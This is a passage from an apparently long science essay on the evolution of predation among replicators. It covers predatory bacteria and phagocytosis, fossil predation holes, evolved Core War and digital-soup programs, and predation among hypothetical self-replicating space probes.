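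Some predatory bacteria can live without killing, which suggests that predation could begin easily. A bacterium that releases enzymes to digest dead matter already makes much of what it needs to digest a living neighbour, so predation would take few extra resources and the invasion condition would be easier to meet. This is an inference from how these bacteria live now, since nobody has watched one of their lineages begin to hunt.

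### Swallowing prey whole

Amoebae and many other single-celled hunters eat by phagocytosis, in which the cell folds its outer membrane around a particle and digests it in an internal compartment. Almost all cells that do this are eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi. Bacteria and archaea have no nucleus. Archaea are a separate group of single-celled organisms that included the main ancestor of eukaryotes.

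To engulf its prey, a cell must be larger than the prey and have a surface that bends. A eukaryote also needs a skeleton of branching protein filaments to push the membrane outward, and compartments to confine the digestive enzymes. A cell with only some of these features may catch nothing, whereas an enzyme that leaks out of a bacterium is useful straight away.

*The origin of phagocytosis in Earth history* (Mills, 2020) reviews why archaea seem unable to engulf other cells. The archaea most closely related to eukaryotes have actin, the protein that forms the filaments used in engulfing, but they lack many of the other proteins needed. The first of these archaea grown in culture is only half a micrometre across, which leaves little room inside for prey.

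Energy may be another obstacle to engulfing food. Bacteria and archaea produce most of their usable energy at the cell membrane, and the biologist William Martin and colleagues argued that a cell that folded this membrane around its food would digest the membrane too. On this view, engulfing could not evolve before mitochondria, the energy-producing compartments of eukaryotic cells, which descend from a captured bacterium. *Multidomain ribosomal protein trees and the planctobacterial origin of neomura* (2020) rejects the argument because engulfing cells digest only what the membrane encloses and return the membrane itself to the surface.

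A bacterium from the sea off Palau now provides a counterexample. Shiratori, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Phagocytosis-like cell engulfment by a planctomycete bacterium*, described *Candidatus* Uab amorphum, which is 4 to 5 micrometres across and changes shape as it crawls over surfaces. It engulfed several kinds of bacteria and a tiny alga, but not a yeast about its own size. It stopped moving and eating when the researchers added a chemical that blocks an enzyme cells use to handle energy. It has no mitochondria, and except perhaps for one actin-like protein, its genome contains no recognisable relatives of the eukaryotic genes for phagocytosis. Shiratori and colleagues concluded that it probably evolved engulfing separately. *Candidatus Uabimicrobium helgolandensis* (2024) reports a second bacterium of this kind.

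Engulfing is therefore possible without mitochondria. It seems to be much rarer among bacteria than attack from outside, but biologists overlooked these two engulfing bacteria until recently, and there may be more.

### When did engulfing begin?

Biologists disagree about whether the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes could already engulf prey. If it could, this ability may have evolved only once among eukaryotes. If not, several of its descendants evolved the ability separately, and the rare step was probably the evolution of the flexible skeleton they all inherited.

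The case that engulfing evolved separately in different lineages rests on how much its machinery varies. Yutin, Wolf and colleagues (2009), in *The origins of phagocytosis and eukaryogenesis*, found that different eukaryotes share very few of the proteins involved. Bremer, Tria and colleagues, in *Ancestral State Reconstructions Trace Mitochondria But Not Phagocytosis*, worked backwards from the traits of living species and could trace mitochondria, but not engulfing, to the common ancestor. Martin worked on that study, so its result is not independent of the energy argument.

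Mills adds evidence from diet. Lineages that live by eating others tend to lose the ability to make some amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, because their prey supplies them. Uab amorphum, for example, can apparently make only six. Fungi and some other groups have kept the pathways that predators tend to lose, so the common ancestor must have had them too and probably did not depend on prey. The evidence does not rule out an ancestor that absorbed dissolved food and occasionally swallowed a particle, an intermediate possibility that Mills discusses.

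On the other side, Cox, Papoulas and colleagues (2026), in *A protein interactome for the last eukaryotic common ancestor*, combined more than 26,000 protein measurements from 31 species to infer which proteins worked together in that ancestor. They found the complex that makes branching actin filaments and several proteins that amoebae and mammals use to engulf things. They conclude that these results "strongly support" an engulfing ancestor. But they acknowledge that cells use much of the same machinery to push out projections, for example when crawling, and a protein's present role in amoebae does not establish what it did more than 1.5 billion years ago.

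Attempts to date phagocytosis have also failed to settle whether it came before or after mitochondria. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, estimated when the genes behind branching filaments split from their relatives, and put both dates between 2.9 and 2.06 billion years ago. Phagocytosis as eukaryotes now perform it cannot be older than these genes. Kay and colleagues did reject accounts in which mitochondria came before the cell's other complex features, but *Eukaryogenesis* (2026) calls this rejection premature because it rests on one type of analysis.

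Bacteria that live inside other cells may help show when cells began eating bacteria. The Scientist reported on a study of one such group, the Legionellales, whose members share molecular tools that protect them from digestion. Their common ancestor therefore probably lived inside cells that ate bacteria. The researchers dated that ancestor to 1.9 billion years ago, give or take a few hundred million years, but the estimate depends on a single chemical trace in ancient rock. *Quantifying the energetic costs and growth benefits of phagocytosis* (2026) puts the origin of phagocytosis much later, at roughly a billion years ago.

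All these dates leave a long period in which life existed without engulfing eukaryotes. de Nooijer, Holland and Penny (2009), in *The Emergence of Predators in Early Life*, doubted that such a period was plausible. They simulated very simple cells, and under a wide range of conditions some evolved early in the run into larger cells that ate smaller ones. Either engulfing predators existed long before the earliest evidence of them, or the necessary equipment was much harder to evolve in real cells than in simulated ones. The rarity of engulfing among living bacteria favours the second explanation.

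### Holes in fossils

Holes in the victims are the most direct evidence of ancient attacks. Two of the sites in the table below are much older than the rest, and their evidence is the weakest.

| Age | Site | Holes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 to 1.73 billion years | McDermott Formation, Australia | Ovals 0.46 to 0.84 micrometres long, in one fragment of a sheath or cell wall | Possible |
| About 1.65 billion years | Ruyang Group, China | Gaps of 3.5 to 4 micrometres in a piece of tube | Needs confirmation |
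| 1.15 to 0.9 billion years | Shaler Supergroup, Canada | Round and oval holes in several kinds of microfossil | Oldest generally recognised examples before 2025 |
| 780 to 740 million years | Chuar Group, Arizona | Holes, some shaped like half-moons, in the shells of amoebae | Widely accepted |
| 635 to 541 million years | Brazil | Holes about 0.2 millimetres wide in three tubes of *Cloudina*, an early animal with a shell | Possible |

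*A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (Javaux, 2025) reported the Australian holes. They have a regular shape and size, whereas growing minerals leave irregular or angular gaps and decay breaks a wall down unevenly. They are about three to five times as wide as those *B. exovorus* leaves, and similar to some of the younger holes from Canada and Arizona. Modern single-celled hunters called vampyrellids pierce the walls of algae and fungi in a similar way and feed on the contents.

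In 2020, before Javaux's report, Mills proposed that the common ancestor of living eukaryotes might be less than 1.2 billion years old and that modern engulfing evolved after it. Mills noted that if predators made holes more than 1.2 billion years ago, these two claims could not both be true. The Australian holes would be such a case if eukaryotes made them, but one fragment is little evidence for so large a conclusion.

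Shells roll around on the seabed, and *Drill Holes and Predation Traces versus Abrasion-Induced Artifacts Revealed by Tumbling Experiments* (2013) reports that abrasion alone can produce holes that look like the work of a drilling predator, so counts of such holes may overestimate predation. *Ecological interactions in Cloudina from the Ediacaran of Brazil* (2017) calls its examples "possible predatory holes". They are round to oval, enter the tube at right angles, and seem to continue inward, as drilled holes would, but there are only three of them.

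Single-celled organisms in what is now Yukon, Canada, were making mineral scales about 810 million years ago. Some researchers think the scales were armour that made the cells harder to pierce or swallow, which would be a less direct clue that predators existed.

### How common are predators?

Most animal species eat other consumers. Román‐Palacios, Scholl and Wiens (2019), in *Evolution of diet across the animal tree of life*, collected the diets of 1,087 kinds of animal, sampling each major group in proportion to its number of species. They classed 63 per cent as carnivores, 32 per cent as herbivores and 3 per cent as omnivores, and could not classify 2 per cent. When they allowed for undescribed species, their estimate for carnivores rose to between 75 and 85 per cent.

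Their definition of a carnivore, however, covers any animal that feeds on organisms that cannot make their own food, so it includes parasites and animals that filter bacteria from water. The share of predators in the sense used here must be smaller, since a tapeworm does not destroy its host to feed.

Many living carnivores may have inherited their diet through an unbroken line from the common ancestor of all animals, rather than evolving it independently. Román‐Palacios and colleagues estimated a probability of about 93 per cent that this ancestor, which lived more than 800 million years ago, was a carnivore. Related animals also tend to have similar diets. On a scale where 0 means that related species are no more alike in diet than unrelated ones, and 1 means that they are as alike as their family tree would predict, animals scored 0.79. Switches from eating animals to eating plants were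 about twice as common as switches the other way.

Earlier studies based partly on fossils concluded that the first animals were not carnivores. Much of their disagreement with later work is over the definition of a carnivore, because the earlier studies either excluded filter feeders or required one mobile animal to attack another. An ancestor that strained bacteria from seawater would be a carnivore only under a broader definition.

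Plants give a better count of separate origins because their ancestors made their own food. *Distinctive plastome evolution in carnivorous angiosperms* (2023) reports that flowering plants evolved the ability to trap and digest animals at least 13 times. *Molecular Phylogenomics Reveals the Deep Evolutionary History of Carnivory across Land Plants* (2023) counts at least 12 origins, and *How the diversity in digestion in carnivorous plants may have evolved* (2025) counts at least 11. These origins date from about 95 million to 2 million years ago. Pitcher-shaped traps alone evolved at least six times.

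Predation can arise repeatedly even in organisms that get their energy from sunlight, but it is rare among flowering plants. Botanists recognise about 810 to 830 carnivorous species out of roughly 300,000, or less than 0.3 per cent.

### Why consumers weigh so little

Counting by mass gives a very different picture from counting animal species. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues published a census of all living matter on Earth, measured by carbon content. *The Woody Planet* (2020) summarises the total as about 550 billion tonnes, with about 450 billion in plants and about 2 billion, or less than 0.4 per cent, in animals. Most of the rest is bacteria, fungi and other microbes, and the census did not count the predators among them separately.

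Wood exaggerates the contrast between plant and animal mass, since much of a tree trunk is dead. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* (2026) treats 90 per cent of plant carbon as non-living wood, which would leave 45 billion tonnes of living plant matter, still more than 20 times the mass of all animals.

Animals' total mass is so small mainly because energy is lost each time one organism eats another. A plant eater leaves part of the plant uneaten, passes some of what it swallows as waste, and burns much of the rest to move and stay alive. Only what it turns into its own body is available to whatever eats it. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* (2025) cites a classic estimate by the ecologist Raymond Lindeman that about 10 per cent of the energy at one feeding level reaches the next. At that rate, if plants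 store 1,000 units of energy, plant eaters can store about 100, their predators about 10, and the next predators about 1.

The 10 per cent figure is well below the conversion efficiencies of 45 and 85 per cent used in many food-web models, partly because it also counts prey that die uneaten. The same 2025 study cites evidence that predator mass grows as the three-quarters power of prey mass. If prey mass increases 16-fold, predator mass increases only eightfold, leaving half as much predator for each tonne of prey.

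Consumers can nevertheless outweigh what they eat, if their food grows fast enough. Bar-On and colleagues found this in the sea, where most producers are microscopic algae and bacteria that live for only days. The animals that eat them live longer and so accumulate more mass, although less energy passes through them. On land, where trees can stand for centuries, producers outweigh consumers. Consumers could not survive in either place if they replaced the producers.

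### What predators do to their prey

Even a small mass of predators can have large effects on how their prey evolve. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019) grew populations of *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled green alga, with *Paramecium*, a single-celled predator that filters small particles from the water. Within about 750 generations, two of the five populations evolved multicellular structures. None of the populations without the predator did.

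A likely reason is size, because a filter feeder can't swallow a cluster too big for it, much as Uab amorphum failed to engulf the yeast. But some single-celled algae also form groups temporarily when predators are around, without evolving. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* (2021) tested whether the grouping was inherited. The researchers exposed ten genetically uniform lines of the same alga to a rotifer, a tiny animal that eats algae. After 500 generations the algae had evolved a heritable tendency to grow in groups, and the same mutations had appeared in every grouped strain examined. Some of the mutations helped the algae survive, and others reduced the disadvantages of living in groups.

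Several researchers have suggested that predators that ate other eukaryotes drove the spread of new kinds of eukaryotes about 800 million years ago, and that the ancestors of some multicellular groups escaped by becoming too big to swallow. The experiments make this explanation more plausible, but they cannot establish what happened then. Mills notes that the apparent burst of new kinds may partly reflect which rocks people have searched.

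Eating can also lead to partnership. The chloroplasts that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae descend from a cyanobacterium that an early eukaryote took in but did not digest. Many biologists think the host engulfed it as food, although Mills considers other ways of entry possible. If the host did engulf it as food, feeding led to the origin of plants, which now make up most of the living mass on land. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic compartments in a separate event 90 to 140 million years ago, probably by engulfing a cyanobacterium.

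### One history of life

All known life descends from a common ancestor, so the natural record is in effect a single trial of what replicators do over billions of years. Within that record, the number of separate origins of predation matters more than the number of predatory species. If lions and spiders both inherited meat-eating from the first animals, they count as one origin. Biologists have no comparable count of the lineages that could have become predators but did not.

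Even predators that arose separately can share digestive enzymes. Carnivorous plants from different families use many of the same ones, which suggests that they adapted genes they already had. Bacteria can also pass genes to one another. Shiratori and colleagues found that *Uab amorphum* may have acquired the genes for three of its digestive enzymes from relatives of *Bdellovibrio* or *Myxococcus*, which were already predators, although its way of swallowing prey appears to have evolved independently.

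## What do programs do when they can rob or overwrite each other?

Write protection kept Tierra's programs from damaging one another, so the programs that exploited others were parasites, not predators. Core War, a game that A. K. Dewdney introduced in *Scientific American* in May 1984, has no such protection. Coding Horror's *Core War* quotes the story that inspired Dewdney, about a program called Creeper that did nothing but copy itself and spread through a company's network until it crowded out useful programs. In the story, someone then wrote a second self-copying program, Reaper, to destroy the copies of Creeper.

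### Programs written to fight

In Core War, two players each write a program in a simple language called Redcode, and a simulator puts both programs into a circular memory. Dewdney's March 1985 column, *Computer Recreations*, describes a memory of several thousand cells, and 8,000 is now typical. Each cell holds one instruction, and the simulator runs one instruction from each program in turn. Any program can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. An instruction called DAT stops any process that runs it, so some programs scatter DATs through the memory. Others search for the opponent before attacking, or copy themselves to so many places that the opponent cannot destroy every copy. The last program still running wins.

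Killing an opponent in this game is usually interference rather than consumption. The memory starts out mostly empty, so the winner needs neither the loser's instructions nor its space.

In *Core Wars Genetics* (1991), Perry evolved Core War programs from random code with a genetic algorithm, which scores programs and breeds from the best. Successful fighters appeared within a few generations, and Perry called their behaviour predatory. But the genetic algorithm did the copying, so the programs did not use their victims to make copies of themselves.

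The same is true of a much larger experiment, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, in place of random mutation. The model wrote new programs and altered old ones, and the researchers' software tested them in battle and kept the better ones. At each step of a battle, the programs still alive share a fixed number of points. If one of two programs dies halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and the survivor with 1.5, so the scoring rewards killing from the start.

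The researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 opponents written by people. Together the evolved programs beat or tied 96 per cent of these opponents, but a single evolved program beat or tied only 28 per cent on average. In 96 longer runs, each new program had to fight all the earlier champions at once. The champions then improved against human-written programs that they had never met, and one beat 80 per cent of them. Champions from different runs also came to perform alike against the same opponents, though their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only in the average over many runs. The best programs won largely by being hard to kill, because they split into many parallel processes and an opponent had to stop all of them.

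Some champions formed loops, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These loops were common when each new program had to beat only the latest champion, and 77 per cent rarer when it had to beat the last ten. Natural selection is closer to the first arrangement, because extinct rivals exert no selection. This suggests that a lasting champion is less likely in nature than in the full version of the experiment.

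### Copying onto a neighbour

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which programs have to do their own copying and can copy themselves only by overwriting another program. The simulation starts with a soup of 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions, including ones that copy a byte from one place to another, and all other byte values do nothing. The simulation repeatedly picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result as one program, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. It never adds, removes or rewards a program.

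In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within about 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. The researchers describe this as a reaction in which a replicator and its "food", another program whose bytes it ignores and overwrites, become two replicators.

Early on, replicators overwrite random code, which is no more predatory than a plant growing over bare ground. Later, they overwrite other replicators, which is predation in the same borderline sense as in Hash Chemistry, since the attacker takes only its victim's space. Once identical replicators fill the soup, overwriting doesn't change the population, because each attack removes one copy and adds another.

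Replicators can also be destroyed. When the researchers placed one hand-written replicator in a random soup, its copies took over in only 22 per cent of runs. In about half of its meetings, the other program is in front and runs first, and may destroy the replicator before the replicator can copy itself.

The first replicators to take over often did not last. In one run that the researchers traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355, zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators that could tolerate the zeros took over. The researchers also ran 16-byte programs on a grid, using the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Several variants that copied themselves two bytes at a time coexisted there until replicators that used the processor's block-copy instruction replaced them all. In another language, several variants were still competing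 after 20,000 steps.

Replicators did not appear in every language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose from random code even after billions of executions. None arose in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator either. When the researchers inserted a replicator by hand, however, its copies often took over quickly, so replicators can spread in a language even if they don't readily arise in it.

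Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion for the BFF soup in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same group. They built a detector that recognises a single replicator, whereas the earlier study could only detect that replicators had taken over. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average, while drawing programs at random, with no interaction, took 29 million. But random drawing took only 450,000 when half the bytes were working instructions, and a further adjustment cut this to 94,000. These results weaken the 2024 study's claim that interaction between programs produces replicators. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, since a program cannot overwrite another without interacting with it.

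Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, examined which replicators spread when programs must also solve a task. They put 524,288 random Z80 programs on 32 grids and assigned each grid a polynomial for its programs to calculate. Programs that solved their task got a chance to interact 70 to 100 per cent of the time, with more chances for those that used fewer steps. Programs that failed got a chance 30 per cent of the time. Programs that could not copy themselves were overwritten even if they solved their task.

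The first replicators used all 32 of their bytes for copying, and the number of tasks solved fell as they spread. Replicators that needed only a few bytes for copying then displaced them and had room left for the calculations the tasks required. Without any tasks, the same replacement still happened, but more slowly, because the compact replicators withstood mutation better. The most reliable copiers therefore won, and they needed no separate means of attack because copying themselves already destroyed the program they overwrote.

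### Theft with a loss

The experiments described so far do not limit the resources a program can use in an attack. *Tapes Together Strong*, by Kunal Jha and colleagues, adds a budget and lets programs rob their neighbours as well as overwrite them.

The simulation starts with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each, which run as Z80 machine code. In each epoch, every program receives 24 units of energy and can store up to 255. The simulation then joins the programs in pairs, and each pair forms a loop of 64 bytes. Each program has its own processor, which starts at the program's first byte and can read or write anywhere in the loop. Every instruction uses one unit of energy. The chance that a program runs the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with 150 units whose partner has 50 runs three out of four instructions on average. At the end of the epoch, the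 simulation cuts each loop in half and returns both programs to the population.

There is no command for reproducing, so a program has to evolve code that writes its own bytes over its partner's. The researchers wrote an efficient 11-byte replicator by hand and estimate from it that 24 units of energy are enough to make a copy with some left over.

An extra instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner and gives the thief 80 per cent of it, a conversion efficiency of 0.8. If a theft takes 16 units, the thief gains 12.8 and the other 3.2 are lost. With these values and 11 units used for copying, the researchers' formula gives the following changes in a program's energy over one meeting.

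| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

Stealing leaves a program 12.8 energy units better off, whatever its partner does. But two programs that steal from each other end up with less energy than two that don't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, with random partners and no memory of past meetings, defection (here, stealing) outcompetes cooperation.

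Here, populations that started from random bytes evolved replicators that rarely stole, even though any program could meet any other. This was true for every theft size the researchers tried, and also when programs could set the size themselves.

In one recorded meeting, a thief lost even after taking the lead in energy. The thief had 157 units and its partner had 200, and two thefts put the thief ahead by 179 to 165. But by then the partner had overwritten the thief's first STEAL instruction. When the thief's processor returned to that spot, the new code sent it to an instruction that stopped it. The partner then copied itself over the whole of the thief.

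### Do errors or waste explain it?

Jha and colleagues offer two reasons why stealing fails. Lost energy slows both programs, which in their theory leaves more time for harmful mutations. Programs that do not steal also save energy from one epoch to the next and run faster in later encounters.

To find out whether mutation was responsible, they switched it off. They seeded 1 per cent of a random soup with working replicators and 1 per cent with the STEAL instruction, then ran the simulation for a million epochs. Thieves stayed below 20 per cent of the population, both with random partners and on a grid where programs met only their neighbours, so mutation was not what kept their share low. In a usual invasion test, a new kind of thief would appear among established replicators, whereas here both groups started out rare among random code.

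Larger thefts did worse in this test. Stealing fell sharply when the size of a theft rose from 16 to 32 units, which fits a limit that the researchers derived. Suppose that a thief steals with every instruction it runs and needs 11 instructions to copy itself. Each instruction then uses 1 unit and wastes a fifth of the theft. Two programs with no savings have 48 units between them, so the thief runs out before it has finished if

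11 × (1 + 0.2 × theft size) > 48,

which is true for thefts of more than about 17 units. Real thieves may steal only once or have savings to draw on, so the limit is a rough guide.

Thieves might also have stayed rare because theft wasted energy, in which case they should do better when less is lost. The researchers ran ten simulations for each combination of four theft efficiencies and six theft sizes. They also shortened STEAL to a single byte so that it would evolve more easily and survive mutation better. On average, thieves made up 21 per cent of the population at 25 per cent efficiency, 17 per cent at 50, 21 per cent at 75 and 20 per cent at 95, so efficiency alone made no clear difference.

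The share of thieves showed no steady trend with theft size either. Thieves averaged 11 per cent of the population when a theft took 4 units, 31 per cent at 16, 8 per cent at 24 and 30 per cent at 64. The formula for running out of energy cannot explain the rise between 24 and 64 units. The share of thieves correlated only weakly (0.14) with the amount a thief gained per theft, which explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. The researchers did not test an efficiency of 100 per cent, because theft would then destroy nothing and the dilemma would disappear.

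### Before or after the theft

Jha and colleagues looked for what, besides waste, might limit stealing. They used a much simpler model with 1,000 agents, each of which either always cooperates or always steals. When two cooperators meet, each gains 2 units of energy. When a thief meets a cooperator, the thief gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. When two thieves meet, each loses 0.5. One agent's strategy then replaces the other's, and the chance that an agent's strategy survives equals its share of the pair's energy.

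Suppose a cooperator and a thief meet with 10 units each. If the theft comes before the contest, the thief enters the contest with 13.5 units and the cooperator with 8, so the thief has a 13.5/21.5, or about 63 per cent, chance of winning. If the contest comes first, each has a 50 per cent chance because both still have 10 units. Thieves took over the population under the first rule and cooperators under the second, although the payoffs were the same.

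Cooperators won because stealing cannot help the thief's strategy in a meeting once the contest is settled. Both places then hold the winner's strategy and keep their energy, so if the cooperator wins, the energy that the thief took ends up with a cooperator. The outcome then depends on how each kind does when it meets its own kind. Cooperators gain energy from one another and thieves lose it, so cooperators enter later contests with more. Cooperators also won when the copying came before the theft, since each pair then consisted of two cooperators or two thieves.

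In another version, each agent inherited one of the three timings along with its strategy, so timing could evolve too. The agent that won control of a meeting imposed its own timing. Cooperators took over if two thieves lost energy or broke even when they met. If two thieves gained a little, cooperators kept a substantial share but did not take over.

This is good evidence that waste alone does not protect a population, because thieves won under one timing even though the losses were the same. It is weaker evidence about the machine-code programs, whose energy shares change after every instruction and which can do far more than steal and copy. It also gives little reassurance about living predators, because *Bdellovibrio* digests its victim before building new cells from the contents, which is closer to the timing under which thieves win.

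### Unequal energy

In the main experiments every program received the same energy supply. When the researchers made the supply depend on a program's place on the grid, well-mixed populations remained simple replicators with little stored energy. The researchers describe this as a collapse and attribute it to the unpredictable supply, not to a return of programs that steal. Populations whose members met only their neighbours did much better. Efficient replicators evolved first where energy was plentiful, and their descendants then spread into poorer areas.

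Even when energy was supplied equally, programs that met only their neighbours evolved more complex code and became more alike. Stealing stayed rare without this spatial structure when energy was equal, but replicators needed it to stay efficient when energy was unequal.

The energy supply also had to be about right. With too little, programs starved before they could copy themselves, and with too much, they didn't need one another's energy. The researchers tried amounts from 12 to 64 units and chose 24.

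### Cooperators that overwrite their neighbours

If eating a rival means taking its energy, these results count against the stronger claim as a general rule, because thieves could gain energy from every meeting and still did not dominate. They did persist, though, averaging a fifth of the population across the tested values of efficiency and theft size. That fits the weaker claim that exploiters of some kind arise almost everywhere.

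In one variant, stealing did become widespread. The researchers cut off the energy supply to any program that held more than 128 units, always let the program with more energy run first, and added an instruction for giving energy away without loss. A program above the limit could then gain energy only from other programs. When each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population, even though programs met only their neighbours. Giving energy away became common instead after a small change to the rules, which took the energy for each instruction from the program whose memory it used.

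The programs that the researchers call cooperators also harm others, because they reproduce by overwriting their partners, as the programs in *Computational Life* do. Jha and colleagues state that cooperation here means only not stealing energy. In their formal account, a new copy also inherits whatever energy remains in the place it takes over. Suppose a program with 100 units overwrites a partner with 50. Apart from running costs, the program and its copy then hold 150 units between them. If the program first steals 16 units, they hold only 146.8, because 3.2 units are lost in the theft. Since overwriting a partner already captures all its energy, theft helps only if it determines which program finishes copying first.

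By the definition used here, a "cooperator" that overwrites another replicator is a predator, and a more efficient one than the thief. This limits how far the experiment bears on the stronger claim. It is evidence that selection need not favour taking energy by force before a kill, but not that replicators evolve to leave their rivals alone, because under its rules a program can reproduce only by destroying another.

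A fairer test would give programs empty space to copy themselves into, so that variants that attack their neighbours would have to outcompete variants that don't. Stringmol comes closer to this because its strings can copy only into empty cells, and something like predation still evolved there.

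## Would self-replicating space probes prey on each other?

A self-replicating probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself from raw material at each star it reaches and sends them on to other stars. Unlike the programs in *Tapes Together Strong*, it would have empty space to spread into. Astronomers and physicists have argued for more than 40 years about whether such probes would consume one another, and have developed the argument further than anyone has for other physical machines.

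Predation among self-replicating probes has been proposed as an answer to the Fermi paradox. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. If other civilisations exist in the galaxy, some should be far older than ours and should have reached us by now, but we see no sign of them. Self-replicating probes make this harder to explain, since a few launches could fill the galaxy. If the probes ate each other, however, they might be too rare to notice. Whether this explanation works depends on how many probes would be left, which researchers have tried to work out with equations.

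### The missing probes

In 1975 Michael Hart argued from the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth that no other civilisation has colonised the galaxy. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-copying machines, which need no life support and which the senders pay for only once. In a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, the biologist Leonard Ornstein summarised Tipler as claiming that if extraterrestrials existed, the galaxy would be so full of their machines that we could not have missed them.

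Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, calculates that if each probe builds two copies, 24 generations yield 424 billion probes, enough for every star in the galaxy. According to Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, published estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy range from 4 million to 300 million years. The galaxy is much older, at about 10 billion years.

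Wiley also estimated how many probes should be in the solar system now. The cautious estimate is 100. It assumes that 100,000 societies (including colonies) have existed, that a tenth of them sent probes, and that each of those ran one mission, which reached 1 per cent of the galaxy's stars and left one probe at each. The generous estimate is 100 billion.

According to Science Frontiers, a digest of research news, some critics replied to Tipler in letters in 1982 that radiation in space might alter the machines' programs and so change their goals. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman developed this objection. They argued that a probe might mutate so that it attacked its makers or ignored the limits on its copying, and that its descendants could then turn the matter of the galaxy into more probes. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*,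 gives their figure as about 10^47 probes after 150 generations, which would then cannibalise each other. Sagan and Newman concluded that no prudent civilisation would build such machines.

*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) makes a milder version of this case. A civilisation would learn little from visiting thousands of similar stars, and a vast number of probably intelligent machines might be dangerous, so the fear could outweigh the gain. Both versions require every civilisation to be prudent, because they fail if even one launches probes carelessly. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites an argument by Jason Wright and colleagues that explanations requiring all civilisations to behave alike are highly dubious.

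### Predators and their shadows

Another explanation is that careless civilisations do launch probes, but predation among the probes slows their spread. In *Astrobiology*, a review of the field, Chyba and Hand (2005) criticised writers on galactic colonisation for relying on exponential growth and ignoring ecology. They asked why evolving probes should not come to prey on one another, an idea they credited to the biologist Steve Palumbi. The result would be a food chain of machines, and standard ecological equations predict that predation would slow their increase and therefore their spread. Chyba and Hand warned against "mentally endowing such machines with a desired fixed behavior", because evolving systems change to suit their own immediate needs.

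They claimed only that predation would slow the probes down, and they admitted that nobody could choose the numbers for a predator-prey model with confidence. If the probes would fill the galaxy in 300 million years without predators, predators would have to slow the spread more than thirtyfold to keep the galaxy unfilled after 10 billion years. If the probes would fill it in 4 million years, predators would have to slow the spread 2,500-fold.

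Wiley doubted that predators could slow the probes' spread much, because they would have to catch their prey. Animals wander, rest and feed in places where predators can find them. Probes would move away from their home star as fast as they could, and at a tenth of the speed of light, one could hardly catch another between stars. Probes would be vulnerable while they stopped to build copies, but predators would have to stop to copy themselves too. A predator that copied itself less often could travel faster, but it could gain on the probes in only one direction at a time.

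Suppose a wave of probes advances at an average of a tenth of the speed of light, including stops. After 10,000 years it has spread 1,000 light years in every direction, and a predator arises on its eastern edge. The predator's descendants spread back through the occupied stars at the same speed. The western edge starts 2,000 light years ahead of them and moves as fast as they do, so they remain 2,000 light years behind it until the probes reach the edge of the galaxy.

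In the east, the predators eat the probes that would have gone further, leaving an unvisited region beyond them that Wiley calls a predator shadow. If predators arose at enough places around the home star, their shadows would join up and confine the expansion. Wiley grants this but replies that regions reached by different civilisations would overlap, so a handful of civilisations could together fill the galaxy if the shadows stayed separate.

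This argument is convincing about the outward wave. Takeuchi and Hogeweg's simulated replicases survived in much the same way, by spreading into empty space ahead of their parasites. But the argument shows only that probes would reach most stars. Whether they would still be there depends more on what happens behind the wave than on its speed. In the example, predators arrive at the western stars 20,000 years after the probes, a short delay on a scale of billions of years. Wiley accepts that perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless probes in a finite galaxy, though he sees no reason to assume that predators are perfect or probes defenceless. If predators that lethal could eat nothing else, they would then starve, leaving the galaxy empty.

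### Counting hunters and hunted

The standard way to calculate what happens is with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed independently in the 1920s. If *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators, then

d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy*.

The *x* prey copy themselves at rate *α*. Each of the *y* predators catches a fraction *β* of the prey per unit of time, so together they remove *βxy*. Those catches produce *δxy* new predators, and predators die at rate *γ*. The conversion efficiency is *δ*/*β*.

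The predator population is steady when *δx* = *γ*, so *x* = *γ*/*δ*. The prey population is steady when *y* = *α*/*β*. The number of prey at balance therefore depends on how fast the predators die and how fast they multiply by eating prey, not on how fast the prey copy themselves. Faster copying by the prey raises the number of predators at balance. Away from the balance, the two populations rise and fall in staggered cycles, with a period of 2π/√(*αγ*) for small swings.

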